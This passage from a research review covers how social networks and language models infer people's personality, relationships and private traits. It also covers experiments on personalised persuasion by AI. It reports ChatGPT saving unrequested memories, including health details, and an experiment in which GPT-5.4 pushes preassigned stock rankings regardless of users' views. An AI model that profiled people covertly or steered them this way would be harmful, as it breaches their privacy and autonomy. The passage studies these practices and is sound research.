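Other researchers asked how the network around a pair relates to the strength of their tie. In *The Social Bow Tie* (Mattie, Engø-Monsen and colleagues, 2017), the two people are the knot of a bow tie. Their shared friends are in the middle, and the friends that only one of them has form the two wings. If the two people have k₁ and k₂ contacts and share n of them, the overlap of their circles is

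n / (k₁ + k₂ − 2 − n)

This is the number of shared friends as a fraction of everyone else that either person knows.

Mattie and colleagues tested the idea on 75 villages in southern India and on three months of calls from a European mobile phone company. In both networks, ties with more overlap tended to be stronger. Ties tended to be weaker when the friends in each wing were tightly knit, perhaps because such groups draw the two people apart. In the villages, their better method estimated tie strength to within one point on a 12-point scale for 55.3% of ties.

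This study measured tie strength by the contact between two people, not by how close they felt. In the villages, it counted the kinds of contact they had, such as visiting, lending money or going to temple together. In the phone network, the measure was based on time spent talking, so an adult son who calls his mother every day out of duty would have a strong tie with her.

The findings on overlap and dispersion are compatible. Shared friends generally help separate stronger ties from weaker ones, but they are a poor way to identify the person who matters most to someone, because a colleague can easily have more friends in common with them than a spouse does.

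Conversations help to identify the type of a relationship, which can be more useful to know than its strength. Choi, Budak and colleagues (2021), in *More than Meets the Tie*, searched a tenth of all tweets from 2012 to 2019 for phrases such as "my dear husband" followed by a username. They found 9.6 million pairs of users in five categories: social (such as friends and neighbours), romance, family, organisational (such as colleagues) and parasocial (fans and the celebrities they follow).

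The categories differed in language and timing. People swore most at friends and least at colleagues. Colleagues wrote to each other more during working hours, and dating couples wrote late at night more than married ones did, possibly because married couples were at home together.

The researchers then trained a neural network on tweets, user profiles and network measures, after removing the tweets that revealed the correct category. They scored it with F1, which reflects both the share of a category's members that a model finds and how often its predictions of that category are correct. The model scored 0.70 when the categories were equal in size, compared with 0.20 for guessing, and 0.58 when they were in their natural proportions.

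Both results apply to relationships that one person announced publicly. The model might do worse on relationships that people keep private, such as affairs, estrangements and some same-sex relationships. Choi and colleagues also ran the model on a million pairs who had not announced anything, and it labelled 23% of them as romantic. They checked that these pairs tweeted at the expected times of day, but not whether any particular pair was a couple.

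### Language models that read private conversations

Researchers can use a language model to look for evidence of closeness in what people say to each other, such as an apology or a shared joke. Recent results with private messages are discouraging, even though these messages seem like the ideal material.

For *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) obtained about 2.4 million Instagram messages from the archives of 80 Americans aged 12 to 18, many at risk of depression or suicide. They used ten language models to predict each participant's answers to a set of questionnaires from messages in the preceding 30 days. The models ran on the researchers' own secure computers, so no outside company received the messages.

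One questionnaire had four items about belonging, including "I feel close to other people on social media". When models predicted teenagers' scores on these items from messages, the correlations with actual scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.05 across four ways of selecting and organising the messages. The same models did better on experiences that appear directly in messages. With the best method, the correlation was 0.38 for how often teenagers discussed mental health with friends and 0.31 for discrimination on social media.

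The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they judged belonging mainly by expressions of affection, which made up 45.7% of the evidence they cited for it. One model gave a teenager the maximum score of 7 based on affectionate emojis, two-way conversations and shared activities, but the teenager's own score was 2. Ding and colleagues point out that a supportive message shows someone offered support, but doesn't show whether the recipient felt supported.

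They conclude that better models could find more evidence but could not detect a feeling that the messages don't express. This is persuasive for people who never express the feeling. However, lonely teenagers might write differently in ways that stronger models, which were available, would detect and these models did not. Only 78 teenagers answered the belonging items, so the study could also have missed a weak relationship. The items concern friends and followers in general, so the result doesn't show whether a model can tell a teenager's best friend from an acquaintance.

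In one of the study's methods, the models wrote notes on up to 25 conversations per teenager, including who talked more and whether the other person was probably a close friend, romantic partner, relative, classmate or acquaintance. The researchers used these notes to predict the questionnaire answers but did not measure how accurate the relationship guesses were. This is a clear case of collateral inference, because a system meant to assess mental health also produces a list, of unknown accuracy, of a teenager's likely romantic partners.

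*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a prototype that combines personality and relationships. It builds a "digital twin", an AI character that imitates a user, and keeps updating a profile with 22 dimensions, including the Big Five, loneliness and attachment anxiety. Each new estimate counts for more when the language model's stated confidence is higher. For example, suppose the profile puts extraversion at 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and the model now estimates 0.8 with a confidence of 0.75. The system converts that confidence to a variance of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Because the two variances are equal, the profile moves halfway, to 0.65. One weakness is that a language model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as the earlier work on ChatGPT found.

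In tests on Reddit comments, GPT-5.4's average error on the Big Five was 0.265 with this system and 0.268 with a direct request for scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither result is impressive, since guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of 0.25 if the true scores were spread evenly over the scale.

A separate part of the prototype tracks the state of a relationship, including its mood and where it might be heading. Lin and colleagues tested only whether models could tell if there was conflict. The best model was right 90.9% of the time, while two smaller models that ran on the researchers' own machines were right 50% to 53% of the time. Detecting conflict is different from estimating closeness, since close couples argue more than distant acquaintances do.

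### Closeness is a fact about two people

None of these studies compared its estimates with how close both people said they were. Gilbert and Karahalios asked only one person in each friendship, Flamino and colleagues used students' answers but not their friends', and Choi and colleagues relied on one person's public statement. The two 2026 studies don't score the closeness of particular pairs. These studies therefore provide little evidence on how well current language models estimate closeness, and none on whether they can detect when one person feels closer than the other.

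Measures such as the number of shared friends or the total length of calls between two people are the same for both, so they cannot show whether the two see their relationship differently.

The limit can be calculated. Suppose that the two people's closeness ratings have a correlation of ρ across many pairs, and that both sets of ratings have the same mean and spread. The best single score for a pair is the average of its two ratings. The correlation of that score with individual ratings is

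√((1 + ρ) / 2)

If ρ is 0.5, the result is 0.87. A score for the pair can therefore be quite accurate overall but miss what one of them might most want to hide, such as affection that the other doesn't return. Estimating that requires evidence of how each person acts toward the other, such as who starts conversations and who leaves messages unanswered.

Using data from both people's networks can also improve predictions. Dispersion depends on whose network is measured, so Ben's score in Ana's network may differ from Ana's score in Ben's. When Backstrom and Kleinberg ranked a user's 20 most likely partners by the lower of the two scores, the hit rate rose from 50.6% to 53.4%.

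### What friends' data reveal about someone who discloses nothing

People cannot fully control what others learn about their relationships, because the other person in each relationship can also reveal it. If Ana hides her friend list but Ben, Carl and Hana leave theirs public, her name still appears on all three. Someone who collects enough public lists can rebuild much of her network and calculate dispersion for it. An app that collects many users' phone contacts can obtain similar links between people who never installed it.

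A person's friendships can also reveal facts unrelated to friendship. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, inferred people's university subjects, employers and cities from public data on 1.1 million users of Google's app store and its former social network, Google+. Such inferences rely on homophily, the tendency of connected people to resemble each other. If most of a man's friends studied computer science at the same university, he may well have studied it there too.

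Their method uses votes to infer a target's attributes. The program gives the target a fixed number of votes and passes them to friends and to people who have reviewed the same apps or share a listed attribute. It repeats this several times, returning some votes to the target in each round so that people closely connected to the target keep more of them. It then divides each person's votes among the attributes on that person's profile. If Denver receives more votes than any other city, the program predicts that the target has lived in Denver.

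The program correctly inferred cities for 57% of users. For the half of users it was most confident about, it was right more than 90% of the time. An attacker who can choose victims, such as a fraudster, would care more about the second figure.

The program also used the targets' own public reviews, so this was not a pure test of people who disclose nothing. Friends seem to have contributed more than reviews, though. The combined method's precision was over 20% better than that of methods using only friends, and around 100% better than that of methods using only behaviour. It is less clear that the approach would work for personality. Friends often live in the same city because they met there, but an extravert may have many quiet friends.

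Private messages expose other people more directly. In the Instagram study, the teenagers wrote 32% of the messages in their archives, and nearly 8,000 other people wrote the rest. The teenagers had agreed to the research, as had the parents of those under 18, but most of the other people had no part in the decision. The researchers replaced names with numbered labels and did not read the messages. A company that asks users to upload their chats for a personality or compatibility score would also receive messages from other people, for whom the user cannot consent.

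## Field studies of what assistants and apps infer from people's own data

Three studies from 2026 used people's own data to examine two questions that prediction studies don't answer: what an assistant records about its users in everyday use, and which conclusions people object to. One analysed the notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. In the other two, research software drew conclusions from people's phones and chat histories, and participants then said how accurate the conclusions were and how they felt about them.

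### What ChatGPT saved about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps details from past chats for use in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The participants used the right of access under European data protection law to get their chat histories from OpenAI, then donated them to the researchers.

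ChatGPT saved each memory by calling an internal tool, which left a standard confirmation message in the exported chats. The researchers searched for these confirmations, then traced each one to the saved text and to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

The researchers searched those messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to see how many memories users had asked for. They found requests for only 84 memories (4%), so ChatGPT appears to have saved the rest without being asked. The true share of requests may be higher, because the search terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the memories without being asked.

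GPT-4o then labelled the contents of the memories. It found personal data in 28% of them, and the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, in 7%. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

These percentages are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%. The 28% also seems to reflect a narrow reading of the law. The law treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably includes every memory in someone's account. The figure is better understood as the share of memories with identifying details, such as a name or facts about the person's economic or social position.

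GPT-4o labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological content, and its judgments on this label matched the researchers' 93% of the time. The label is broad, covering emotions, beliefs, intentions and several other mental states, and 73% of the psychological memories recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Other entries were more intimate, such as one describing a user who "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family" and another recording a fear of failure in career decisions.

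A recorded fear of failure is some evidence of neuroticism, and a note about loneliness is evidence about someone's relationships, although Dash and colleagues did not look for Big Five traits or how close users were to other people. The 2,050 memories came from conversations with almost 23,000 user messages, so anyone who obtained the list would get this evidence without searching those messages.

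Most of the memories recorded things that people had told ChatGPT. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. A long history will contain many of those words by chance. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

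GPT-4o's judgments of whether each memory followed from the user's history are more informative.

| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of memories | Example of a user's message | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | Asks for questions to put to an employer at an interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Logically inferred | 14% | Asks for cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy from a better diet |
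| Weakly supported | 5% | Asks for bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | Uploads a file and asks for a cover letter | The user's name |

Some of the "unsupported" memories probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not access. That leaves about one memory in five that went beyond what the user had said, and most of the published examples are small inferences.

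### Rewording questions, and the newer memory system

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users what ChatGPT might save from a question and suggests a less personal wording. A language model running outside ChatGPT predicts the memory, then rewrites the question so that it no longer refers to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

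The researchers used three publicly downloadable models to predict the memories ChatGPT saved from users' messages. They either gave a model ten examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on about 87 messages from five users. The best model's predictions scored 0.70 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the real memories. When the researchers also predicted memories for messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing, the number of memories grew several times over, and the share with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. A less selective memory feature could therefore collect a much larger amount of sensitive material from the same chats.

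The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the new wording less personal than the original in 94% of cases for the fine-tuned model and in all cases for the model with examples in its prompt. Two of the researchers judged the same rewordings, and their figures were 100% and 96%. They considered ChatGPT's answers still useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

This test was easy to pass because the judges only had to say which of two wordings revealed less, so a rewording could win and still reveal a lot. One reworded health question still mentioned hunger, frequent urination and a high blood sugar result, because a useful answer depended on them. The researchers also do not report checking what ChatGPT's memory feature would have saved from the new wordings.

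ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, as OpenAI describes in *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement. Saved memories arrived in April 2024 as a list that ChatGPT added to during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on many past chats at once. The June 2026 version relies on an improved form of this process, which keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers and shows the user a summary.

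Dash and colleagues counted only entries on the saved list, so their percentages may not apply to the newer system. A process that combines many chats can probably infer more than one that writes a note after a single message. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT's memory of earlier travel planning includes a user's preference for a quiet dinner over a crowded bar. This preference, which OpenAI presents as useful for planning a trip, closely resembles an item on an extraversion questionnaire.

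The new system is also harder for users to inspect. In its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and warns that the summary may omit details and that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. To remove a saved detail completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where it first came up and any other source that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" deletes none of those sources.

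### What a phone's contents reveal

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied what an app could infer after a user grants it common permissions. They built an app, Priva-See, and paid 465 American adults $15 each to install it on their own phones. It collected up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photos, favouring screenshots and photos in folders with names such as "private" or "secret".

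Two open language models analysed the data on a secure university computer system. They were told to draw conclusions about sensitive subjects, including health, politics and relationships. The system then picked the five conclusions about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, so the results do not cover everything the models inferred.

About 25% of the conclusions concerned location, 17% finances, 11% relationships and 8.5% medical conditions. Many depended on a single label. A calendar entry titled "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" showed that one participant was taking medication for ADHD. Others came from the organisations listed in people's contacts, such as a rheumatology centre or the gay dating app Grindr. People also use the organisation field to note how they know someone. From a contact saved as "John Smith, Tinder", an app can infer that the phone's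 owner probably met him through dating.

Priva-See's conclusions about relationships concerned matters such as whether someone was using a dating app or had received a flirtatious message. It did not score the Big Five or estimate closeness. About 24% of its conclusions were about "the user or someone close to them", and about 10% were about family or a relationship. It also exposed people who had never installed it. For example, it inferred from a calendar entry for an ultrasound that one participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

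Participants rated 49% of the conclusions accurate, 17% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues consider this a lower bound on what companies could achieve, because companies have more data, more computing power and models trained for the purpose. That is plausible, but vague wording probably raised the accuracy ratings. For example, many people could truthfully agree that they or someone close to them had struggled with a mental health problem. The researchers also did not show participants conclusions drawn from a stranger's phone, so it is unclear how often such statements fit by chance.

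Of the errors that participants explained, a third involved income. The software tended to assume that people earned about as much as their neighbours, and this sample was poorer than the general population. Another 19% concerned timing, such as treating a past activity as current. In 12%, the fact was right but was about someone else. For example, the software concluded from photos of someone beside a horse that the participant might own or ride one, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter.

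Some correct conclusions had equally weak support. The software identified one participant as a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. The same reasoning would mislabel any neighbour who belongs to another church or to none.

Before and after using Priva-See, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their data. Their comfort fell for all four kinds of data. The researchers' statistical model estimates the size of this drop for a typical participant who began with an even chance of being comfortable.

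| Data | Chance of being comfortable before | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 50% | 24% |
| Calendar | 50% | 31% |
| Location | 50% | 32% |
| Contacts | 50% | 37% |

In reality, people were already much less comfortable with sharing contacts than with sharing the other data.

Comfort fell further among people who disliked the conclusions about them. Radway and colleagues report that accurate conclusions also made comfort fall further, but for three of the four kinds of data, their estimates are compatible with accuracy having no effect.

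Afterwards, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they would not, and thirteen people said they would be more willing to share. They stated these intentions immediately after an unsettling demonstration, to researchers who were plainly interested in privacy. The study had no comparison group and did not check which permissions people granted later.

### Which inferences people accept

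In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their software, called the Reflective Layer, picked out facts from a person's messages and drew further conclusions from them. If someone asked for help with an email requesting sick leave, it might conclude that they felt pressure to keep working while ill. Participants could trace each conclusion back to the messages it came from.

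The software sorted its conclusions into six categories, including psychological traits and relationships. In each category, participants rated one conclusion that stood out to them and one that the software had classified as especially sensitive. Together, they rated 215 conclusions.

Participants were generally more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Average comfort was 3.17 for conclusions that people found intrusive but unsurprising, and much lower, at 1.74, when the conclusions were also surprising. One woman responded to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated by saying, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she had not expected her chats to reveal it.

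Inaccurate conclusions were much more likely to cause discomfort than accurate ones. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 conclusions they considered inaccurate (65%), compared with 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9%). Similarly, Priva-See's users were comfortable with 66% of the accurate conclusions but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. This may be partly because people are more likely to call a conclusion accurate when they like it. But the pattern also suggests that profiling can bother people because it is wrong about them, so they would not welcome poor accuracy as a form of privacy protection.

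Several mistakes came from treating everything in a chat as information about the user. The Reflective Layer attributed a detail from a job description to the participant who had pasted it in. It inferred from a brainstorming session for a course that another participant was interested in acting. Personality estimates from chat logs could go wrong in the same way, since people often paste in text they did not write, or ask for help with tasks that reveal little about them.

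People also rejected some accurate conclusions, seeing no good reason for the system to know 23 of the 166. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and did not want it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another felt that a correct conclusion about legal records and gender identity was a violation, particularly in the current political climate.

Who would use a conclusion mattered even more. Participants rated their comfort with three uses on a scale from 1 to 5.

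| Use of the conclusion | All conclusions | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves its conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose which ads to show | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

This fits Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on where information flows and on what terms. Participants had chosen to use ChatGPT and got something in return, but they had no such arrangement with advertisers. However, each question combined the recipient with the purpose, so the study can't separate their effects. A platform that used the same conclusions to sell something might also have scored poorly.

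Participants wanted to correct or delete wrong inferences and to keep some accurate ones from leaving the platform. They thought inferences relevant only to one task should expire with it. Some wanted the platform to ask before sharing anything with outside companies. Seeing the original messages helped them decide, because it showed whether the software had misread a request or had good grounds for its inference. Monteiro and colleagues therefore recommend separate controls for forming, keeping and sharing an inference instead of a single opt-out. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

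The sample was small and very familiar with AI, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what other users would accept. Participants also examined the conclusions in private, for research, and could choose which ones to share. They might have been less curious about the same list if an employer had it.

### What companies say they infer and use

Priva-See and the Reflective Layer show what software can infer, but not whether any company makes the same inferences or acts on them. To find out, outsiders depend heavily on what companies disclose. Google and Apple require app developers to declare how they handle data, but neither can verify what happens on a developer's servers, as Radway and colleagues point out.

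OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations to choose advertisements. On a help page for advertisers, OpenAI explains that its system considers the context and intent of the current conversation and, for users who have ad personalisation turned on, selected signals from the rest of their ChatGPT use. In the announcement of its advertising test, OpenAI lists past chats and memory among the things that shape the ads. Users can turn personalisation off, but OpenAI will still choose ads to suit the current chat.

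OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. During the test, the company also kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. It is unclear from these statements whether a memory about loneliness, for example, could affect the ads in a later chat about holidays.

Advertisers might still learn something about a person who clicks their ad. They can give OpenAI hints about which conversations suit an ad, so someone who clicks one meant for wedding-planning chats may well be planning a wedding.

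OpenAI's description shows that memory can influence advertising, but it concerns the topics people discuss. It is not evidence that OpenAI scores users' personality or estimates how close they are to other people. The low ratings for advertisers in the Monteiro study also do not establish how people feel about this arrangement, in which the platform keeps the information and chooses the ads itself.

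The dating app Tinder has been more explicit about personality. In June 2026, it described its optional Photo Insights as short AI-generated descriptions of a user's "interests, personality, or lifestyle", based on the user's photo library. Software on the phone selected photos, which Tinder temporarily uploaded and shared with an AI provider. Users then chose which descriptions to keep. Tinder used those they kept to suggest profile photos, present users to potential matches and explain its recommendations. It warned that some descriptions might be wrong and might touch on sensitive subjects such as religion or politics.

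A matching feature called Chemistry could use the same descriptions, together with people's profiles, activity on the app and answers to questions. Tinder said Chemistry recommended profiles "with a high chance of sparking a conversation", but gave no figures for the accuracy of these estimates of compatibility. It also did not say whether "personality" meant anything like a Big Five score or just a phrase such as "adventurous".

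By November 2026, Tinder had rewritten its page on photo scanning. The new version does not mention inferring personality and presents the scan mainly as a way to suggest photos, interests and text for a profile. The new wording does not show that the analysis changed. Tinder still says it uses insights from the photos to personalise the app and "better connect you with others". In June, users could review the insights before Tinder used them and delete them later. According to the November page, users can decide what appears on their profile, but the page describes no way to review or delete the insights.

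## Experiments on what inferred traits and ties can be used to do

An estimate of someone's personality gives others power over that person only if it helps them change what the person does or believes. Researchers test whether it does by showing people messages that fit their personality and comparing the effects with those of other messages.

An experiment can show what an advertiser gains from knowing someone's personality only if it compares a tailored ad with a generic one. Without the generic ad, if extraverts prefer a phone ad about parties to one about quiet evenings, it is unclear whether the first ad is unusually good for them or the second unusually bad. Most of these experiments also take traits from people's own questionnaire answers, which an advertiser rarely has.

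### Assistants that adapt to their users

One of the most recent experiments, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), found that personality made little difference. In it, 240 American investors ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought.

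For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their Big Five scores from a 20-item questionnaire, so it used exclamation marks and emojis with a very extraverted person. Separately, for half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their values and to facts such as their job, age, income and household.

| | Changed their ranking | Average move toward the AI's ranking (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
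| Manner not matched to personality | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Manner matched to personality | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| Arguments not tied to circumstances and values | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Arguments tied to circumstances and values | 59.2% | 1.48 |

Matching the AI's manner to people's personalities may have led a few more of them to reconsider, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Tying the arguments to people's circumstances brought them closer to the AI's ranking, while matching its manner to their personalities did not. Participants who received arguments tied to their circumstances noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more likely to be right.

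The investors' jobs, incomes and values would therefore have been more useful than their Big Five scores to anyone trying to steer them. However, the AI used personality only to decide how to talk, not to choose its arguments, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Personality matching might matter more over many messages than in a single one. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 people evaluated messages meant to support behaviour change. Their evaluations were more strongly associated with how many personality-matched messages they saw overall than with whether any particular message was matched.

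### Ads written for a personality

Results are more favourable when a language model uses personality to choose the content of a message. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* on 1,788 people, whose traits they measured by questionnaire. The prompts were very simple, such as a request for an iPhone ad "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

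In a sub-study, 471 people compared ads written for opposite ends of a trait. A person who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion preferred the ad written for extraverts by 0.29 standard deviations more. The figure was 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, and there was no effect for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

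The final study compared personalised ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote an ad for each of 297 people based on their most extreme trait. Among people seeing their first ad for a weekend in Rome, those who saw a personalised ad rated it 0.31 standard deviations more effective and were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were not significant.

Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects, of which 20 were significant. The effects on what people said they would pay tended to be weaker than those on how persuasive they found the ads, and no one bought anything.

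Matching also has small effects on how people rate political ads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies in Britain, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Participants rated ten ads and answered a questionnaire on openness. Participants found an ad less persuasive when its appeal was further from their own level of openness. The effect was clear for real Facebook ads, weaker for versions rewritten by ChatGPT, and not quite significant for versions by the older GPT-3.

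Simchon and colleagues estimate that a typical improvement in matching would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of an ad passed the middle of a five-point scale, which is far from changing a vote. A follow-up experiment on the same trait, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, suggests that labels on targeted ads would give people limited protection.

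### Where tailoring added little

Experiments that measure changes in political opinion have mostly found little benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments on four issues for 8,587 Americans. The tailored arguments used one to nine facts the participant had reported, such as age, religion or political party.

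| Message | Increase in support compared with no message |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to the participant | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to the wrong facts | 3.12 points |

The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages was not significant, and using more facts did not help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that testing one model with one way of prompting cannot show that personalisation never works. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

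In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Giving the models information about participants' opinions, and in some cases their demographics, did increase persuasion, by an average of 0.43 percentage points. No method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

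The two Hackenburg studies did not use personality traits, so they do not directly contradict the results for iPhone ads. They also measured people's views on an issue, which are probably harder to change than their preference between two ads. And generic messages from a language model may already be so persuasive that tailoring adds little. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, an AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade participants, even when it didn't personalise its advice.

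Tailoring can also backfire. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages tailored to the wrong facts were half as persuasive as generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly reports that charity appeals written for the wrong demographic group consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies.

### What happens when the trait is only an estimate

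An advertiser who infers personality from posts will often get it wrong, which weakens any effect found with questionnaires. The size of the loss can be calculated. Let T be a person's questionnaire score and Y their preference for the extraverted ad over the introverted one, both in standard deviations. Suppose that

Y = βT + noise

The advertiser has only an estimate, E, whose correlation with the questionnaire score, T, is r. People with an estimate of E have an average score of rE, so their average preference is rβE. The effect therefore shrinks from β to rβ. At r = 0.3, roughly the accuracy of untrained models on Facebook posts, the effect is 70% smaller.

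The table applies this to the results for ads written by language models. It also shows the effect at r = 0.443, the accuracy of the chatbot secretly instructed to assess its users.

| Effect | Questionnaire | Inferred, r = 0.3 | Inferred, r = 0.443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on extraversion | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Matching on conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Matching on openness | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
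| Personalised Rome ad, rated effectiveness | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalised Rome ad, willingness to pay | $117 | $35 | $52 |

The last two rows also assume that an ad for the wrong personality does as much harm as an ad for the right one does good. If it does more harm, an advertiser with poor estimates might do better by sending everyone the generic ad.

Effects this small are hard to study because an experiment needs about eleven times as many people to detect an effect 0.3 times as large (1/0.3²). A company with millions of users can easily run an experiment that large, but most university researchers cannot.

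The calculation also assumes that the estimate is useful only because it reflects the trait. The data used to make it may reveal other things that affect how people respond. Someone who posts about nightclubs may like an ad about parties because they like nightclubs, whatever their extraversion score. Inferred traits could then work better than the table suggests, but the advertiser would be exploiting a known interest and might not need a personality score.

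### The Facebook advertising experiments

The best-known evidence for targeting by personality comes from real ads and inferred traits. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select users by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans had unusually high or low average scores on a trait. They inferred each person's trait from a single Like, for example treating people who liked "Stargate" as introverts.

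| Campaign | People reached | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Ads that matched or did not match extraversion | 54% more purchases, no difference in clicks |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Ads that matched or did not match openness | 38% more clicks, 31% more installations |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | An ad for introverts or the company's usual ad, both shown to a largely introverted audience | 30% more clicks, 15% more installations |

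The study's headline result of up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases combines figures from two campaigns. Both figures come from comparisons with mismatched ads, which may exaggerate the benefit over a generic ad. The puzzle game campaign compared a new ad with the company's ordinary one, but the new ad may simply have been better written. Matz and colleagues present additional evidence that better writing was not the whole explanation.

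Purchases were also rare, which the percentages don't show. About 15 of every 100,000 women who saw a matching beauty ad bought something, compared with 10 of every 100,000 who saw a mismatched one. Matching made almost no difference to any one woman's chance of buying, but it was valuable to the retailer, which spent about £8 on advertising per purchase with matching ads and £10 to £16 with mismatched ones.

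Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the campaigns were not true randomised experiments. The researchers chose an audience for each ad, but Facebook's software selected who in that audience saw it, and such software is designed to favour people who are likely to respond. If it showed the matching beauty ad mostly to frequent online shoppers and the mismatched ad mostly to other women, the matching ad would sell more even if personality had no effect.

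In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that this could be a problem for field studies in general but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results. Each beauty ad sold better to its intended audience, which supports their argument. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one of the ads, that ad should have sold better to both audiences. But the software could have favoured different kinds of people for each combination of ad and audience, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

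In the crossword campaign, the two ads may have reached different kinds of people. The higher installation rate came mainly from people low in openness, of whom 18,210 saw the matching ad and 8,926 saw the other. An even random split would not produce such unequal groups. The researchers may have spent more on one ad, or Facebook may have delivered the two differently. The groups in the beauty campaign were nearly equal in size, but they could still have contained different kinds of women.

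The tools that platforms offer for comparing ads still have this problem. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes research showing that these tests can show each ad to a different mix of people, so they do not support the same conclusions as a randomised experiment. The Facebook campaigns are reasonable evidence that targeting people by their Likes can sell more, but weaker evidence that personality is the reason.

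### Persuasion in everyday use

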